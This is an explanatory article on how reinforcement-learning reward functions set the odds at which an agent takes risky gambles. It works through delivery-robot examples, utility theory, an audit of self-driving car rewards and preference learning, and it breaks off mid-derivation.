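# How Reward Design Makes an Agent Gamble in a Stochastic Environment

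## Rewards, chance and risk

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. Everything the agent acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes the environment, picks an action and receives a reward. Designers write the rule that produces the rewards, or fit it to data such as human judgements, and a learning method then looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward on average. Many environments are stochastic, meaning the same action can lead to different results. In such an environment, an agent may pass up a safe, tolerable result and take a gamble that will probably end badly. This can happen even when the learning method works correctly, if the rewards are set so that the gamble earns more on average.

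For example, a delivery robot might stand at a garden gate with a parcel for the front door. It could leave the parcel at the gate, which is safe, but the customer would have to come out and fetch it. It could instead try the icy path, with a one in five chance of getting the parcel to the door and a four in five chance of slipping and wrecking both itself and the parcel.

One delivery, from setting off to the drop at the gate, the drop at the door or the wreck, is an episode. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions, here as simple as "always try the path" or "always use the gate". The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards counted for less:

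G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 100 that arrives at the third step adds 81 to the return, and at γ = 1 the return is the sum of the rewards. The robot examples below use γ = 1 and a single reward at the end of the episode, so the return equals the reward the designer assigned to the outcome.

Suppose the robot's reward is 100 for reaching the door, 10 for the gate and −10 for a wreck. The expected return of an option is the average of its possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. The path has a 20% chance of reaching the door and an 80% chance of a wreck, so its expected return is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−10) = 12. The expected return of the gate is 10. A robot that maximises expected return therefore takes the path, and four deliveries in five end in a wreck. No one delivery yields 12, which is the average over many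 attempts, but the robot would make the same choice even for a single delivery.

The robot's rewards rank the door first, a drop at the gate second and a wreck last, as the designer wanted. But the robot has to choose between the gate and a path with a large chance of a wreck and a small chance of reaching the door, and it compares the two by expected return. Making the wreck much worse may not stop the robot from gambling if the reward for the door grows too. With −1,000 for a wreck and 5,000 for the door, the path has an expected return of 200. A gamble can therefore have a higher expected return than the safe option even when failure is both likely and extreme. The question is which features of a reward function cause this.

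*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) describes such choices as having three possible outcomes: losing a gamble, not gambling, and winning the gamble. In one example, a video game player can finish the level at once with a single action, or go after more points first and risk dying when the time runs out.

### Ranking and spacing

Chance is what makes the sizes of the numbers matter. Imagine first that there is none: the path either holds or does not, and the robot knows which. Each course of action then leads to one known return, and the best policy is the one with the highest. Now replace every return by some increasing function of it, say its cube. The highest return is still the highest, so the best policy stays the same. In a deterministic environment the designer only has to get the ranking of the returns right. (This holds for the return of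 the whole episode. Cubing the reward at each step can reorder the sums.)

Once the ice is back, the ranking of outcomes no longer determines the agent's choice. In all four sets of returns below, the door has a higher return than the gate, the gate has a higher return than a wreck, and the path succeeds one time in five.

| Wreck | Gate | Door | Expected return of the path | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
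| −10 | 10 | 100 | 12 | path |
| −10 | 50 | 100 | 12 | gate |
| −100 | 10 | 100 | −60 | gate |
| −1,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 200 | path |

The second row differs from the first only in the reward for reaching the gate, and the third differs from the first only in the penalty for a wreck. Either change makes the robot turn back. A robot that knew the state of the ice in advance would behave the same way in all four rows.

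Decision theorists have long pointed out that ranking outcomes is not always enough to choose between gambles. An ordinal utility records only the order of preference, so any other numbers in the same order would serve as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance of 2 or 4 with an even chance of 0 or 5. The first option has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order but gives the second option the higher average, 5 against 3.

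Multiplying every return by a positive number a and adding a constant b doesn't change which option the agent prefers, because the average of aG + b is a times the average of G, plus b. Tripling the returns in the first row and adding 7 gives 43 for the path and 37 for the gate, so the path still has the higher expected return. This is called a positive affine transformation, and it is the only kind of change that is sure to preserve every choice. Any other increasing function stretches some gaps between returns more than others, which moves a middle outcome closer to the best one or to the worst.

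Such a stretch may not change a particular choice. When the path succeeds 20 per cent of the time, the robot takes it even after the returns in the first row are cubed. But at 15 per cent, cubing changes the choice. With the original returns, the path's expected return is 6.5, below the gate's 10, so the robot takes the gate. With the cubed returns, the path's expected return is about 149,000 and the gate's is 1,000, so the robot takes the path.

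The difference between ranking and spacing also matters when a system learns its rewards from people. A common method is to show a person two recorded episodes and ask which is better. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the person never makes a mistake, the order of the returns is all that can be learned from the answers, even with unlimited data, which is not enough to find the best policy in a stochastic environment.

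Oddly, a person who makes mistakes can disclose more. Many methods assume that people err more often when two episodes are close in value, by the formula

P(second judged better) = exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂)),

where β sets how reliable the person is. At β = 0.05, and with the returns in the first row, a person would rightly put the gate above a wreck about 73 per cent of the time and the door above the gate about 99 per cent of the time. The two error rates give away the sizes of the two gaps. This depends on people actually erring by that formula. As Skalse and colleagues point out, many other patterns of error would not carry the same information. A designer who relies on comparisons of this kind is thus drawing the robot's appetite for ice from an assumption about how people make mistakes.

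Published reward functions get both ranking and spacing wrong. Knox and colleagues examined rewards from research on self-driving cars and calculated undiscounted returns for the nine papers where this was possible. To test the ranking, they compared a car that stays parked with a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions wrongly gave the crash the higher return. The other two had the order right, so the researchers tested the spacing by calculating how often a car could crash before its expected return fell to that of staying parked. Under all nine, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 and still have an expected return at least as high as a parked car's. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety is not the standard.

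### Utilities and lotteries

If the gaps between returns matter, a designer needs a way to decide how large they should be. A person asked how much better the door is than the gate may give an arbitrary number. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed instead asking which gambles the person prefers. In their terms, a lottery is an option that leads to various outcomes with stated probabilities. A utility is a number assigned to each outcome so that the lottery the person prefers always has the highest average utility.

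The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the method with three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok's utility is then three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. The utilities of Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could be 0, 0.75 and 1, or equally 1, 4 and 5, because the scale's starting point and unit are arbitrary.

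The same method works in reverse on rewards that someone has already written. In the first row of the table, the gate's reward is about 18 per cent of the way from the wreck's to the door's, so the robot would be indifferent at an 18 per cent chance of success. That is why it went at 20 per cent and stayed at 15. Whether or not the designer thought about ice when choosing 100, 10 and −10, those rewards determine how much risk of a wreck the robot will accept to make a delivery to the door.

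Von Neumann and Morgenstern also showed when such utilities exist. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, restate the four conditions for a reinforcement learning agent:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: preferences do not run in circles.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the lottery is the same.
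- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the agent chooses as if it were maximising the average of some utility function. This function is unique up to a positive affine transformation.

Continuity is the condition that permits the gamble. It implies that any bad outcome is worth risking for a modest gain if its probability is low enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that many people who balk at risking death for ten dollars would still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a tiny chance of being killed by a car. Continuity holds automatically for an agent with finite returns. Whatever finite penalty the designer sets for a wreck, some chance of success below 100% is high enough for the robot to step onto the ice.

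Independence has a better-known problem, which the French economist Maurice Allais raised in the early 1950s. Suppose people face two choices, each settled by drawing one of 100 tickets. The first is between a certain $2,400 and a lottery that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the certain money. The second choice is the same except that tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people now choose the chance of $2,500.

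No set of utilities can produce both answers, because the first requires 34u($2,400) to be greater than u($0) + 33u($2,500), where u is utility, and the second requires it to be smaller. Some theorists conclude that these people are irrational, others that the outcomes need a fuller description (winning nothing hurts more after turning down a sure thing), and others that the theory is too narrow. If an agent maximises expected return and its rewards depend only on the money, no tuning of those rewards can give it this pattern of caution.

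The four conditions yield a utility for a whole history of events, but a reinforcement learning agent receives its rewards step by step. To connect the two, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition. When the same first step is placed before two possible futures, the strength of preference between them must either stay the same or shrink by a factor that depends only on that step. The utility of a history then equals the reward for the first step plus a discount factor times the utility of what follows, which is the formula for the return. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had reached a similar structure by assuming that preferences are memoryless, and found that the undiscounted sum needs a stronger assumption. Under such conditions the return is a utility, so an agent that maximises expected return maximises expected utility in the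 textbook sense.

### Risk in return and risk in outcomes

An agent of this kind is risk-neutral in return. It is indifferent between a certain return of 10 and an even chance of 0 or 20, because it compares only the averages, which are equal. It can still seek or avoid risk in the things people usually care about, such as metres, money or broken robots, because the reward function converts these into return along a curve that the designer chooses.

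Suppose the robot can throw the parcel towards the door. A soft throw always lands 10 metres short. A hard throw lands on the doorstep half the time and 20 metres away the other half, so its average miss is also 10 metres. Let d be the parcel's distance from the door, and consider three rewards that all increase as d decreases.

| Reward | Soft throw | Hard throw (average) | Attitude to spread in distance |
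|---|---|---|---|
| −d | −10 | −10 | risk-neutral |
| −d² | −100 | −200 | risk-averse |
| −√d | −3.16 | −2.24 | risk-seeking |

All three robots maximise expected return, so they are risk-neutral in return. They differ in how the penalty for a miss grows with distance. Under −d², each further metre adds a larger penalty than the one before, so the robot avoids risking a 20-metre miss. Under −√d, each further metre adds a smaller penalty. Going from 10 metres to 20 loses about 1.3 points of reward, while going from 10 metres to the doorstep gains about 3.2, so an even chance of the two has a higher expected reward than a certain 10-metre miss.

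If an agent's reward is the square of the dollars it earns, a certain $50 is worth 2,500 and an even chance of $100 or nothing is worth 5,000 on average. The agent takes the gamble, although both options pay $50 on average. Economists call this reward curve convex because it gets steeper as the payment grows. If the curve were concave, getting flatter as the payment grows, the agent would prefer the certain $50.

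An agent is risk-seeking if it prefers a wider spread of outcomes when the average is the same, so taking a gamble does not by itself show that an agent is risk-seeking. If the hard throw missed by only 6 metres on average, a robot with the reward −d would choose it too, because its average miss would be smaller. To test whether a reward function makes an agent risk-seeking, one has to specify the quantity being averaged and compare options with the same average.

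Some philosophers and economists, including Lara Buchak and Matthew Rabin, object that standard theory conflates how much someone values another unit of a good with how much they mind risk itself. A reward curve also conflates the two. A designer might choose −√d only because the last few metres matter most to customers, without considering risk, and the robot will still gamble by throwing hard.

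## The odds at which an agent takes the gamble

The delivery robot was indifferent between the icy path and the gate at about an 18 per cent chance of success. This is its break-even probability, and a short formula gives it for any gamble. If a gamble succeeds with probability p, its expected return is

p × success + (1 − p) × failure,

where "success" and "failure" stand for the returns of those outcomes. Setting this equal to the return of the safe option and solving for p gives

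p* = (safe − failure) / (success − failure).

An agent that maximises expected return gambles when its chance of success is above p* and takes the safe option when the chance is below it. For the robot, p* is (10 + 10) / (100 + 10).

The same condition can also take the form of odds:

p* / (1 − p*) = (safe − failure) / (success − safe).

The numerator of the right-hand fraction is what the agent loses if the gamble fails, and the denominator is what it gains if the gamble succeeds. The robot risks 20 points to gain 90, so it breaks even at two deliveries to the door for every nine wrecks.

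Suppose now that success is worth 1 and the safe option 0.2, and that the designer changes only the return for failure.

| Failure | Break-even probability | Successes needed per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| −10 | 0.93 | 12.75 |
| −100 | 0.99 | 125.25 |

With no penalty for failure, the agent accepts four failures for each success. The first point of penalty raises the break-even probability by 40 percentage points, but the next nine points add only 33 and the next ninety only 6 or 7. The probability levels off because it cannot exceed 1, while the odds in the last column keep rising in step with the penalty.

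If the safe option and failure both earn 0, the break-even probability p* is 0, so the agent will gamble on any chance of success, however little success is worth. A designer can easily make this mistake by rewarding a finished task with 1 and everything else with 0, which gives a sensible partial result the same value as a disaster. If failure earns more than the safe option, p* is negative, and the agent would choose certain failure over playing safe. If the safe option earns more than success, p* is above 1 and the agent never gambles.

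The formula uses returns, which include every reward and penalty the agent receives along the way. When failures vary in severity, it uses their average return. If half of the robot's falls return −10 points and the other half −200, the average is −105 and the break-even probability rises to 56 per cent.

### Setting a penalty from acceptable odds

A designer can also start by deciding what chance of success would justify the gamble, and then solve for the return of failure:

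failure = (safe − p* × success) / (1 − p*).

With success at 1 and the safe option at 0, this is −p*/(1 − p*).

| Required chance of success | Return for failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1 |
| 80% | −4 |
| 90% | −9 |
| 95% | −19 |
| 99% | −99 |
| 99.9% | −999 |
| 99.99% | −9,999 |

Raising the required chance of success from 50 to 60 per cent takes only another half a point of penalty, while raising it from 98 to 99 per cent takes another 50. Once the required chance is high, dividing the acceptable failure rate by ten makes the penalty about ten times larger. The same arithmetic can set a confidence target for a language model that is allowed to decline to answer. Very large penalties can also cause trouble in training.

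A designer can also raise the break-even probability to 99 per cent by increasing the reward for the safe option instead of imposing a large penalty. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, the safe option has to be worth 0.98. Most people would probably not guess that the safe reward has to be so close to the reward for success, so it is worth calculating.

The formula doesn't determine which odds are acceptable. For cars, Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every consequence of a trip in money, so that the designer doesn't have to invent exchange rates between time, comfort and injury. Governments already price small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation set the value of a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose a ride is worth $20 more to the passenger than staying at home, and the only possible loss is one death. The break-even point is then 580,000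 safe rides for each fatal crash. Including injuries and damage would raise that number.

### An audit of driving rewards

Few designers of driving rewards seem to have worked out such figures. The crash comparisons in the previous section come from an audit that Knox and colleagues released in 2021 and published in *Artificial Intelligence* in 2023. The reward functions it analysed date from 2017 to 2020, so the survey is now historical, but it still shows clearly how to work out the odds from a reward function.

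The researchers gathered all the papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars that they could find in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the survey began, plus some from respected driving venues, for a total of 19. They picked ten arbitrarily for close study and wrote to the authors for missing details. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and conditions for ending an episode. The researchers excluded one of the ten reward functions from the analysis because its task appeared to make collisions impossible.

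For each of the remaining nine, Knox and colleagues estimated the returns of the crash halfway, the parked car, and a third trip in which the car arrives. These are the formula's failure, safe option and success, respectively. They assumed, for example, that the route was one kilometre long where a paper gave no length, and that good driving earns the highest plausible rewards.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Break-even probability |
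|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| Town driving on command (2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none |
| Racing game (2018) | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none |
| Roundabout (2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | none |
| Highway (2019) | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | none |
| Town driving with a motion planner (2020) | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | none |
| End-to-end town driving (2020) | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none |
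| Intersection (2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 83% |
| Driving through a crowd (2019) | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | 96% |

(For the crowd task, the table uses the crash return that follows from the paper's penalty formula. The audit prints −515.71, which does not fit its own break-even probability.)

In the seven rows marked "none", crashing scores higher than parking, so no crash rate is high enough to make parking the better choice. The cause is usually a reward for speed or progress that accumulates during the drive. At the roundabout, a car at the best speed earns 5 points every tenth of a second, and a collision subtracts 10, which is about what the car earns in a fifth of a second.

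An agent that can drive safely has good reason to do so rather than crash. Under all seven rewards, arriving earns at least twice as much as crashing halfway, because a crash cuts off the remaining reward. But if the agent can't drive safely, driving badly would have a higher expected reward than not driving.

In the intersection task, the car receives −0.01 per time step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. A four-second crossing takes 20 steps, so success returns 0.8. A crash halfway returns −10.1. Waiting until the 20-second limit takes 100 steps and returns −1. Trying to cross and waiting have the same expected return when the probability of success is (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1), or 83 per cent, which is about five crossings per crash.

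Part of that tolerance comes from the penalty for waiting. The same paper has scenarios with blocked views and a 60-second limit. If the crossing still takes four seconds, a car that waits there ends with −3, and the break-even probability falls to 65 per cent, although the reward for each event is the same.

In the crowd task, the penalty for hitting a pedestrian or an obstacle is 1,000 × (v² + 0.5), where v is the speed in metres per second. At the trained car's average speed, the penalty is more than 2,300 points, yet the break-even probability of success is still only 96 per cent, or about 25 successful trips per collision. This is partly because a parked car loses 120 points when time runs out.

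To compare these figures with human driving, Knox and colleagues converted them to distance:

kilometres per collision = (p*/(1 − p*) + 0.5) × length of the route.

The first term counts completed trips per crash, and the 0.5 adds the half-trip that ended in the crash. The intersection covers about 20 metres and the crowd task 40, so the results are 0.11 and 1.02 kilometres per collision. For people, the researchers used police-reported crash rates of American drivers by age, and multiplied the rate for 16- and 17-year-olds by 37 to allow for drunkenness. The factor of 2,000 mentioned earlier applies to the stricter of the two reward functions, and implies that a drunk teenager drives roughly 2,000 kilometres per collision.

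The penalties were far too small for a break-even point of 2,000 kilometres per collision. By the same formula, a crash would have to return about −180,000 instead of −10 at the intersection, and about −4.4 million in the crowd task.

The comparison with people is rough. Intersections and crowds are more dangerous than an average stretch of road, and police reports miss minor scrapes that a simulator counts as collisions. The estimate for drunk teenagers is a product of two other estimates. But even if these problems skewed the comparison by a factor of a hundred, they would not explain a 2,000-fold gap.

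How the designers chose their numbers probably explains much of the gap. Eight of the research teams described their process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent's behaviour satisfied them. Designers can tune a penalty this way without deciding how many crashes are acceptable, and the result may suit only one learning method in one simulator.

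### Driving rewards since the audit

Later work has taken up some of these criticisms. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) point out that a collision penalty set by hand is often hard to interpret because its effect depends on the size of the other rewards. They call for a framework for validating reward functions. Reward functions from 2025 and 2026 still vary widely in the odds they imply. The calculations below use only published figures for a handful of papers, so they do not replace a second audit.

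Under some recent reward designs, a drive that ends in a crash can still earn more than staying parked, and at least one team accepted this on purpose. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) replaced the usual mixture of driving rewards with a single one, the percentage of the route completed. A full route earns 100 points. A collision deducts one point and ends the episode, so a car that drives perfectly and crashes halfway has a return of 49, against 0 for a parked car. The agent is deterred from crashing by losing the points for the rest of the route. The team kept the penalty itself small so that, early in training, the agent would not score worse by starting to drive than by staying parked.

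An agent can learn well with that deterrent. After training on 300 million samples, the car reached a driving score of 64 on a benchmark of long simulated routes, well ahead of other reinforcement-learning methods. The driving score multiplies route completion by a factor that falls with each infraction, and the reward was designed to match it. Neither the score nor the reward was designed to determine when a car should not drive at all.

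*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and subtracts 0.75 for a collision. Unlike *CaRL*, which ends the episode at a collision, it lets the car continue. A car that collides once and then reaches its goal therefore finishes with 0.25, which is better than the 0 it would get for never moving.

Other recent rewards put a crash below parking but leave the break-even probability low:

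- *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) sets 25 for arrival, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. With a parked car at 0, the break-even probabilities are 29 and 38 per cent.
- *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets 100 for reaching the goal and −50 for a collision, which gives 33 per cent.
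- *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) sets 1 for the goal and a collision penalty that grows with speed and has a randomly drawn base between 0 and 3. At a speed of 10, the break-even probability ranges from 50 to 80 per cent.

These figures count only the rewards for arriving and crashing. The first two papers also use rewards at each step, which would change the results. A low figure means that the rewards for arriving and crashing would not, by themselves, deter a poor driver from driving. The finished car may still drive well, because a method may also control risk outside the reward function.

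*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores the car's planned movements in chunks of 3.2 seconds. If a chunk contains a collision or takes the car more than half a metre off the drivable area, it gets a return of −5, however much progress came first. This ranks the outcomes correctly, but the gaps between their returns still depend on what a good chunk earns. If standing still earns 0 and a good chunk earns 5, the break-even probability of success is 50 per cent. If a good chunk earns 20, it is 20 per cent.

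In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask et al. (2026) deliberately vary the collision penalty between simulated drivers. Each driver has a collision weight drawn from between 0 and 1 and receives that weight as an input. Passing a waypoint earns 0.25 points. In a collision at 10 metres per second, a driver with the highest weight loses 2 points, the reward for eight waypoints, while a driver with a weight of zero loses nothing. Sisask et al. vary the weights to fill the simulated roads with different kinds of drivers, but doing so also lets a single trained network accept different odds depending on the weight it is given.

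Designers can also reduce collisions by changing parts of the reward other than the collision penalty. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) adds a graded penalty for coming too close to other vehicles and obstacles, which warns the car before any impact. In simulated intersections without traffic lights, collision rates were on average 21 per cent lower than with the comparison rewards. The paper also removes the penalty for running out of time, because a car stuck behind an obstacle might otherwise receive a smaller penalty for hitting it than for continuing to wait. In the formula, removing that penalty raises the return of the safe option. The lower collision rate is evidence of better driving, but it does not show how high the risk must be before the car chooses to wait.

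*BXRL* (2026) describes a training run in which an agent learned to drive a simulated car faster, despite crashing more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the extra collision penalties. During the first million steps, the agent learned to slow down and keep to the right-hand lane of a highway, and its survival rate rose from 4 to 37 per cent. By four million steps, survival had reached 85 per cent. The agent then began to drive faster and crash more often. The early progress alone would have suggested that the car would keep getting safer, though this is only one run, offered as an illustration.

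### The car that never moves

Knox and colleagues discuss the usual objection to raising the penalties. A car crashes all the time at the start of training, so with a heavy penalty, the learning method correctly finds that driving at the car's current skill level is worse than not driving. The car then stops moving, gains no further experience and never becomes good enough to make driving worthwhile.

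The break-even formula supports this objection. If arriving earns 1 and parking earns 0, a beginner that completes half its trips will prefer to park once the crash penalty exceeds 1. The break-even penalty rises to 9 for a car that completes 90 per cent of its trips, and to 99 for one that completes 99 per cent. A penalty strict enough for public roads would therefore be far above the level at which a beginner prefers to park.

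In practice, trained cars sometimes stay parked, for more than one reason. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a reward that subtracts 1 for a collision and gives nothing for progress, under which the trained car barely moves. Success and parking both return 0 and a crash returns −1, so the break-even probability is 1. Parking is optimal under this reward, and neither more training nor a larger penalty would change that, because driving earns nothing.

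A car can evidently learn to stand still without any heavy collision penalty. Jaeger and colleagues trained one on an older, more complicated reward and quadrupled the amount of experience used in each update. On many routes the car then got stuck in a local optimum, where it stayed still and collected reward for good position and orientation, and its driving score fell from 34 to 2. With their simpler reward, the same change raised the score from 21 to 38.

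Knox and colleagues reply to the objection that leniency in the reward function is the wrong cure. How large a penalty a car can bear depends on how well it drives at the moment, while the acceptable risk on a real road doesn't. They propose two ways of keeping the strict penalty as the true objective:

- Start training from a policy that already drives reasonably well, so that driving is worthwhile from the beginning.
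- Start with a small collision penalty and raise it as the car improves, until it reaches its true value. The leniency is then a temporary training aid, a form of what the field calls reward shaping, and has no effect on which policy is best once it ends.

The audit did not test this argument about what should work, and the researchers list a practical demonstration as future work. The second proposal also needs careful timing, because a penalty that rises faster than the car's skill will stop the car, just as one that was high from the start would.

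*CORAL* (2026) uses a similar schedule to train a simulated car with a laser scanner. Training gets harder in stages, and the penalty for running a red light starts in the second stage and grows gradually. The reward for reaching the goal also grows, from 140 points in stage 1 to 180 in stage 2 on a route of standard length, while the crash penalty stays constant. If that penalty were 100 and a parked car earned 0, the break-even probability would fall from 42 to 36 per cent between the two stages. The car would therefore accept a higher risk of crashing as training advanced, the opposite of what the reply recommends. To keep the odds fixed, a designer who raises the goal reward has to raise the crash penalty in proportion.

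### Odds in rewards learned from people

Designers could learn the reward from people's judgements instead of choosing these numbers themselves. But as the previous section described, comparisons between finished episodes show which outcome is better, and show how much better only through the pattern of people's mistakes. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) examines how this affects an agent facing a gamble.

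The proof uses a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that leads to a win or a loss of 10 with equal probability. If the win is worth 11, the break-even probability of winning is 10/21, or 48 per cent, and the agent should gamble. If the win is worth 9, it is 10/19, or 53 per cent, and the agent should play safe. Yet in both cases, a person who compares the outcomes without making mistakes prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss.

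One proposed account is that people comparing two short clips of behaviour may judge how good the decisions were, rather than adding up the rewards in each clip. The regret of an action is the expected return of the best available action minus the expected return of the one taken, and the regret of a clip is the sum over its actions. Because regret depends on expected returns, someone judging by it would rate a gamble that paid off and the same gamble gone wrong as equally good. They would rate both above the safe action if the win was worth more than 10 and below it if the win was worth less, so their answers contain information about the odds at which the gamble is worth taking.

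To test the difference, Knox and colleagues built grid worlds of 25 cells. One cell ended the episode with a guaranteed reward of 50, and between one and seven others ended it with an even chance of a win or a loss. Each move subtracted 1 point. The researchers built ten grids for each pair of win and loss amounts. For each grid, they used a formula to generate 3,000 comparisons, with and without random errors. They then learned a reward function from the comparisons and checked whether the resulting policy was close to the best possible.

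| Win / loss | Average of the gamble | Near-best policies, outcomes judged without errors | Near-best policies, outcomes judged with errors | Near-best policies, regret judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / −50 | −24.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 1,000 / −50 | 475 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 / −1 | 49.5 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 100 / −1,000 | −450 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

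Comparing outcomes worked where the sizes of the stakes hardly mattered. With a win of 1, the safe 50 beats even the best result of the gamble, so the ranking alone is enough to choose correctly. With stakes of 100 and −1, the gamble averages 49.5 against a safe 50, so a wrong choice lowers the average by only 0.5. The other two rows have the same ranking from best to worst (win, safe result, loss), but the gamble is the right choice in one and the safe result in the other. The method failed on every grid in those two rows when the comparisons contained no errors.

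Random errors should have helped, but they fixed only one of the two difficult cases, probably because the gaps between outcomes were too large. Under the formula that produced the errors, a gap of 50 points leads to a mistake less than once in a billion billion comparisons, so a set of 3,000 will contain none between the outcomes that matter. The case with stakes of 100 and −1,000 probably succeeded more because of where the fitting procedure happened to settle than because of information in the data. The problem is particularly serious for learning about disasters, because people hardly ever misjudge whether a wreck is worse than a safe stop, which leaves almost no mistakes from which to learn how much worse it is.

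The perfect scores for regret also call for caution, because the comparisons in this experiment were synthetic and the learning method used the same account of judgement that had generated them. Knox and colleagues also collected comparisons from real people, and regret predicted those better than summed reward, but the task involved no chance. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or its outcome, depending on their training and how the question is worded. Judging the decision also requires knowing the odds. A person who thinks the ice is safer than it is will approve of the wrong gambles, and the learned reward will reflect that error.

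A more direct approach is to ask people whether they would rather have the parcel at the gate for certain, or a one in five chance of having it at the door and a four in five chance of a wreck. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory starts from this kind of question, and designers can use the answers to find the break-even probability without relying on anyone's mistakes. They can also test a learned reward in the same way as a handwritten one. Before training a car on it, they can calculate its returns for a crash, a parked car and a completed trip, and find the crash rate above which parking has the higher expected return.

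## Rewards that count only closeness to the target

The break-even formula compares three outcomes, but many tasks have a whole range of them. A thrown parcel can miss the door by any distance, so the designer has to decide how the reward falls as the miss grows. As the soft and hard throws showed, that choice determines whether the robot avoids unpredictable actions or seeks them out.

Let x be the place where the parcel lands, in metres from the door along a straight line, with negative values for a throw that goes too far. Four common rewards are:

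- Quadratic: −x², as in the earlier throwing example.
- Absolute: −|x|, also as in that example.
- Saturating: exp(−x²/(2w²)). This is a bell-shaped curve with a value of 1 at the door and almost 0 far away. The reward width w sets how quickly it falls.
- All-or-nothing: 1 for landing within half a metre of the door and 0 anywhere else.

With a width of 0.5 metres, the saturating reward is 0.61 at 0.5 metres from the door, 0.135 at 1 metre and 0.0003 at 2 metres. The agent gets practically the same reward for missing by 3 metres as for missing by 300.

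Suppose the robot's throws land one metre short on average. The landing points follow a normal distribution, and the robot can choose its standard deviation σ, called the noise. The table gives the expected reward at four levels of noise.

| Noise σ (metres) | Quadratic | Absolute | All-or-nothing | Saturating, w = 0.5 | Saturating, w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0.135 | 0.882 |
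| 0.5 | −1.25 | −1.01 | 0.157 | 0.260 | 0.862 |
| 0.87 | −1.75 | −1.11 | 0.240 | 0.303 | 0.826 |
| 2 | −5 | −1.79 | 0.175 | 0.216 | 0.664 |

The average landing point is the same in every row. The robot does best under the quadratic and absolute rewards when every throw lands exactly a metre short, but it does better under the all-or-nothing and narrow saturating rewards when its throws are erratic.

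Jensen's inequality explains the difference. If a reward curve is concave (bends downwards), the average reward over several landing points is never higher than the reward at their average position. If the curve is convex (bends upwards), the average reward is never lower. A straight line between two points on the curve shows why. The height of the line at its midpoint is the average reward for an even chance of landing at either point, and the height of the curve there is the reward for landing halfway between them with certainty. The line runs below a concave curve and above a convex one.

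The quadratic reward is concave everywhere. Its expected value is −(d² + σ²), where d is the distance from the door to the average landing point, so noise lowers the expected reward by σ² wherever the robot aims. The absolute reward consists of two straight lines that meet in a peak at the door. Noise doesn't change its expected value as long as every parcel lands on the same side of the door, and the small losses in the first rows of the table come from the few throws that overshoot.

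The saturating reward bends both ways. It is concave within one width of the door and convex beyond that, because its second derivative,

((x² − w²)/w⁴) × exp(−x²/(2w²)),

changes sign at x = w. The all-or-nothing reward is an extreme version. Outside the half-metre zone a repeatable throw earns nothing, so the robot has nothing to lose by being erratic. Inside the zone a repeatable throw already earns the maximum, and noise can only lower it.

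### How much noise pays

For the saturating reward, the best amount of noise has an exact formula. Averaging the reward over a normal distribution of landing points gives

expected reward = w/√(w² + σ²) × exp(−d²/(2(w² + σ²))).

Noise pulls the two factors in opposite directions. The first falls as σ grows, because the landing points spread thinly and fewer of them are near any one place. The second rises, because a wider spread reaches further towards the door. To find the balance, write s for w² + σ² and take the logarithm:

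log w − ½ log s − d²/(2s).

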